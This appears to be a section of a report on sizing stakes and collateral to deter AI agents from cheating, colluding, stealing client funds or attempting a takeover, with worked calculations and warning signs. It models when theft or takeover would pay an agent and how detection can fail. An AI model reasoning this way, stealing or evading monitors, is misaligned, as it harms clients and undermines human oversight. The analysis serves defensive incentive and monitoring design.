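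### AgentCity's minimum stake

AgentCity is a proposed economy in which AI agents with different human owners vote on rules, bid for tasks and post a stake on each task they win. If the system catches an agent cheating, it takes a share z of the stake. The stake deters cheating when

S > G/(qz).

This is Becker's condition for a thief that keeps the proceeds, with the factor z included because the thief loses only part of its stake. Ruan and Zhang set z at 0.33 and estimate q at 0.805, so the stake has to be about 3.76 times the gain.

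The estimate of q is for an agent that submits work in the right format but with the wrong meaning. Three agents do the same task, and the system accepts a result if two of them agree. Each honest agent has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the manipulation, and each agent has a 12 per cent chance of being willing to collude.

| Colluding agents | Probability | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 87.5% |
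| One | 27.9% | 75% |
| Two or three | 4.0% | 0% |

The average is 80.5 per cent. But the 87.5 per cent is the chance that at least one of three honest agents notices, and a single objector would lose a two-to-one vote. If two agents have to notice, q falls to 41 per cent and the stake has to be 7.4 times the gain.

The 12 per cent is also an assumption. Ruan and Zhang suppose that 90 per cent of agents would collude if registration were free, and 12 per cent if it required a deposit worth about $2.50. They also say such a deposit hardly deters anyone with a strong motive. If it deterred nobody, the stake would have to be about 143 times the gain.

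They do consider the case where the three agents run on the same model and so miss the same things. In the worst case q falls to 48 per cent, and the multiple rises to 6.3. Using five agents instead of three lowers it to 3.2, if their judgements are independent. They recommend tripling the stake to allow for errors in the estimates, and they point out that no stake deters cheating that the system can't detect. The stakes in their prototype are so small that they deter only cheating worth less than about ten cents. They had not yet reported results from their main experiments.

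#### False accusations and small frauds

AgentCity's formula has no term for honest agents that lose their stakes by mistake. *BE-CTDE* (2026), a design for groups of learning agents that forfeit their stakes when a detector flags them, includes such a term. Because honest agents can also be flagged, the stake deters cheating only to the extent that cheating raises an agent's chance of being flagged. If AgentCity wrongly punished 10 per cent of honest agents, its effective q would fall from 80.5 to 70.5 per cent and the multiple would rise from 3.76 to 4.3.

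The chance of detection can also depend on how much the agent cheats. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) calculates stakes for people who might distort the sensor readings they report. The necessary stake falls from 36.8 to 4.1 times the gain as the distortion grows, because larger distortions are easier to detect. At the paper's 5 per cent false-alarm rate, those multiples imply detection rates of about 8 and 29 per cent. A client that estimates q from large thefts may therefore require too small a stake to deter small ones.

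#### What AgentCity assumes the agent wants

The formula assumes that whoever decides whether to cheat wants as much money as possible on average. In AgentCity, that is supposed to be the human owner, who bears the loss and so has a reason to control the agent. Ruan and Zhang accept that an owner willing to lose the money could keep cheating until the system detected it. An agent with goals of its own might not care about its owner's loss at all, unless the owner can pass that loss on to the agent.

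For the theorem prover, the required stake is 3.76 times $2 million, or about $7.5 million. If the client could recover the stolen money and take the whole stake, a stake of only about $484,000 would be needed at the same detection rate. The larger stake would drive away honest agents. At the 10 per cent cost of capital that Ruan and Zhang use in one example, holding it would cost the prover about $2,060 a day, while the prover earns $1,000 a day. Ruan and Zhang recognise this problem and suggest that small agents could pool their stakes.

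### The Agentic Risk Standard

Hua and colleagues' Agentic Risk Standard sets out who holds the money at each stage of a job. For a task such as writing a report, a third party holds the agent's fee in escrow and releases it once somebody has checked the work. If the agent has to handle the user's money, an underwriter can also agree to cover losses. The underwriter charges the user a premium and may ask the agent for collateral. In one example, a user wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The user pays a premium of 20 cents, and the agent posts $1 as collateral.

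The standard leaves the amount of collateral to the underwriter, but Hua and colleagues test one rule in a simulation. The agent posts this share of the money it handles:

1/(1 + e^(−k(x − m))).

Here x is the underwriter's estimate of the chance that the job will fail, m is the estimate at which the agent must post half the money, and k sets how sharply the share rises. With m = 0.2 and k = 10, a prover handling $2 million would post $500,000 if the underwriter put the chance of failure at 9 per cent, and $260,000 at 1 per cent. The share can't exceed 1, but if q is below 50 per cent, deterring a theft requires a loss larger than the sum the prover could steal.

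The simulated agents have no goals. Each job that goes ahead fails at random, and posting collateral doesn't make failure less likely. Collateral affects only whether the job goes ahead. The agent's chance of agreeing to post it falls from 90 to 10 per cent as the amount rises from almost nothing to the full sum, and if the agent refuses, the user cancels half the time. The number of failures fell by roughly 15 to 20 per cent in one set of tests, but only because users cancelled some risky jobs.

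In the simulation, an agent that takes a job behaves the same with or without collateral. The results therefore can't show that collateral deters agents from risky actions, although Crowdfund Insider's *Researchers Propose Agentic Risk Standard For AI Agent Transactions* reported them as evidence that it does.

This is a reasonable way to model accidents. A user whose agent misreads an order mainly wants the money back, and in simulations an underwriter's cover reduced users' losses by 24 to 61 per cent, depending on the price. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that the researchers see accurate pricing of these risks as the real bottleneck. Pricing is even harder if the agent is planning a theft, because it can work honestly until the underwriter estimates its risk as low and requires little collateral. Hua and colleagues leave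 such strategic behaviour to future research.

### An agent with $2 million within reach

Suppose the prover has posted a $500,000 stake. If the client catches it stealing, the prover loses the stake and future earnings worth $347,000, the value of a year's work at $1,000 a day after costs, including the cost of locking up the stake. We assume that the client recovers the $2 million whenever it catches the prover, and that an honest prover always gets its stake back.

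At q = 0.6, deterring a risk-neutral prover requires a potential loss of at least $2 million × 0.4/0.6, or about $1.33 million. The prover stands to lose only $847,000, so it steals. At q = 0.75, the required loss falls to about $667,000, so the same stake is enough.

The stake fails again if the prover has borrowed 90 per cent of its value from a lender that can collect only from the stake. The prover then stands to lose only $50,000 of its own money from the stake, and $397,000 in total.

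| | q = 0.6 | q = 0.75 | q = 0.75, 90% borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss needed to deter the theft | $1,333,000 | $667,000 | $667,000 |
| Net exposure on the stake | $500,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Lost earnings | $347,000 | $347,000 | $347,000 |
| Total loss if caught | $847,000 | $847,000 | $397,000 |
| Average profit from stealing | $292,000 | −$135,000 | $202,000 |

If an honest prover had only a 95 per cent chance of getting its stake back, the $500,000 would count as $475,000. The conclusion would be the same in all three columns.

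A risk-averse prover is easier to deter. Under CARA with α = 0.000001, gaining $2 million is only about 2.2 times as good as gaining $500,000, and a loss of $847,000 deters the theft whenever q is above 39 per cent. Attitude to risk made almost no difference to the earlier $10,000 theft, but it matters for one this large. The client can't be sure that the prover is risk-averse, so it should still require a stake large enough to deter a risk-neutral one.

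#### A second temptation

Suppose the prover also sees a one-in-100,000 chance of taking over and winning $100 trillion. To a risk-neutral prover, that chance is worth $1 billion. With r = 0.95, the stake would deter the prover only if its net exposure were about $1.05 billion, about 2,100 times what it has posted.

For the CARA prover, the limit on the chance of success is 0.95 × (1 − e^(−0.5)), or about 37 per cent. A stake of about $11 would deter a one-in-100,000 attempt, so the $500,000 stake is far larger than necessary. Even if the prover borrowed 90 per cent of the stake, the limit would be 4.6 per cent.

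### Which inputs matter most

The table starts from the case where q is 0.75 and the prover hasn't borrowed anything, and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Average profit from theft | Net exposure needed against the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$135,000 | $1.05 billion |
| The client can't recover stolen money | $1.36 million | $1.05 billion |
| Chance of detection falls from 75% to 60% | $292,000 | $1.05 billion |
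| The prover borrows 90% of its stake | $202,000 | $1.05 billion |
| Funds within reach rise from $2 million to $3 million | $115,000 | $1.05 billion |
| Lost earnings fall from $347,000 to $30,000 | $102,500 | $1.05 billion |
| Chance of a successful takeover rises to 1 in 10,000 | −$135,000 | $10.5 billion |
| The prover has CARA utility, not linear | −$578,000 | $11 |

(The CARA figure for theft is the difference between the sure sums that the prover would find as good as stealing and as good as staying honest.)

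For the takeover, the prover's attitude to risk matters far more than any other input, and it is also the hardest to establish reliably by testing. For the theft, the most important factor is whether the client can get its money back. If the client pays out in a currency that the prover can move beyond the client's reach within minutes, the client should use the G/q version of the condition, which requires a loss of $2.67 million at q = 0.75.

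If the client can recover the money, the verdict is most sensitive to q, the chance of detection. The theft starts to pay when q falls from 75 per cent to just below 70.3 per cent. By comparison, the funds within reach would have to rise by 27 per cent, to $2.54 million. Alternatively, the net exposure would have to fall by 36 per cent, to $320,000, or lost earnings by more than half, to $167,000. Estimates of q are rarely accurate to within five percentage points, so this client shouldn't feel safe with its $847,000.

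### Why a stake can prevent theft but not a takeover

The client can limit how much the prover can steal by handing over $1 million at a time and getting each batch back before it releases the next. At q = 0.75, this reduces the necessary loss to $333,000, which the stake covers even if the prover has no earnings to lose. This method doesn't work for a $100 trillion prize, because the client can't divide it into batches.

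Better monitoring also helps against theft. Raising q from 0.75 to 0.95 would reduce the necessary loss from $667,000 to $105,000. But better detection doesn't make the stake any more effective against a takeover, because people would notice a failed attempt anyway and nobody could collect the stake after a successful one. Monitoring can still help by making a takeover less likely to succeed.

The remaining option is a larger stake, but the prover doesn't have $1 billion, and lending or giving it the money would create a new danger. Forethought's report on risk-averse AIs warns that a misaligned AI that received an enormous payment for cooperating might soon be in a good position to seize the rest. A prover that got back a $1 billion stake could also spend it on its next attempt.

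A theft can also be the first step towards a takeover. Suppose the stolen $2 million would raise the prover's chance of success by one in a million. To a risk-neutral prover that increase is worth another $100 million, so the theft is worth $102 million and the necessary loss at q = 0.75 rises to $34 million. The verdict wouldn't change if the prover's own money raised its chances in proportion, because the stake would become more valuable too. But it would change if the prover needed the full $2 million at once, for example to buy a company with access to computers it couldn't otherwise use.

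### Signs that an assessment is wrong

An assessment can go out of date even if the client's original estimates were right. The thresholds below are for the prover at q = 0.75.

| Sign | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| The prover's income rises quickly | Its total wealth, and how fast it could rebuild its business under a new name |
| It takes out a loan, an insurance policy or a short position | Net exposure; theft pays if the prover borrows more than about $180,000 against the stake |
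| It leaves money unspent | Whether money still buys anything it needs, and whether it is saving for one large purchase |
| It gains access to more money or new tools | The funds within reach, which must stay below $2.54 million, and its chance of a successful takeover |
| Its retirement date approaches | Lost earnings; theft pays once it has less than about 170 days left |
| The operator installs a new model | The prover's goal, its attitude to risk and its ability to avoid detection |
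| The client changes its monitoring or payment system | The chance of detection, and whether the client could still recover the money |
| The client wrongly takes another agent's stake | The prover's own estimate of r |

Rising income can make an assessment wrong in either direction. The client may be asking for too large a stake, because the prover has more to lose. Or the stake may be too small, because a given stake matters less to a richer prover with logarithmic utility, and a prover whose income grew quickly could probably rebuild it soon after losing it.

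Unspent money also has more than one possible explanation. The prover may have run out of things to buy, in which case the stake does nothing to deter an escape or a takeover. Or it may be saving for the $2.5 million training run. If it has $500,000 in other savings and no honest way to raise the rest, stealing $2 million would let it pay for the run, and the stake may not deter it.

The client should also be suspicious of a prover that readily accepts terms on which honest work would lose money, because the prover may expect to profit some other way.

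Suppose the chance of detection falls from 75 to 73 per cent, the funds within reach grow to $2.2 million, and lost earnings fall to $295,000. Any one of these changes alone would leave the prover honest, but together they raise the necessary loss to $814,000 and lower the actual loss to $795,000, so the theft pays. Whenever one input changes, the client should therefore update all the others and redo the calculation.
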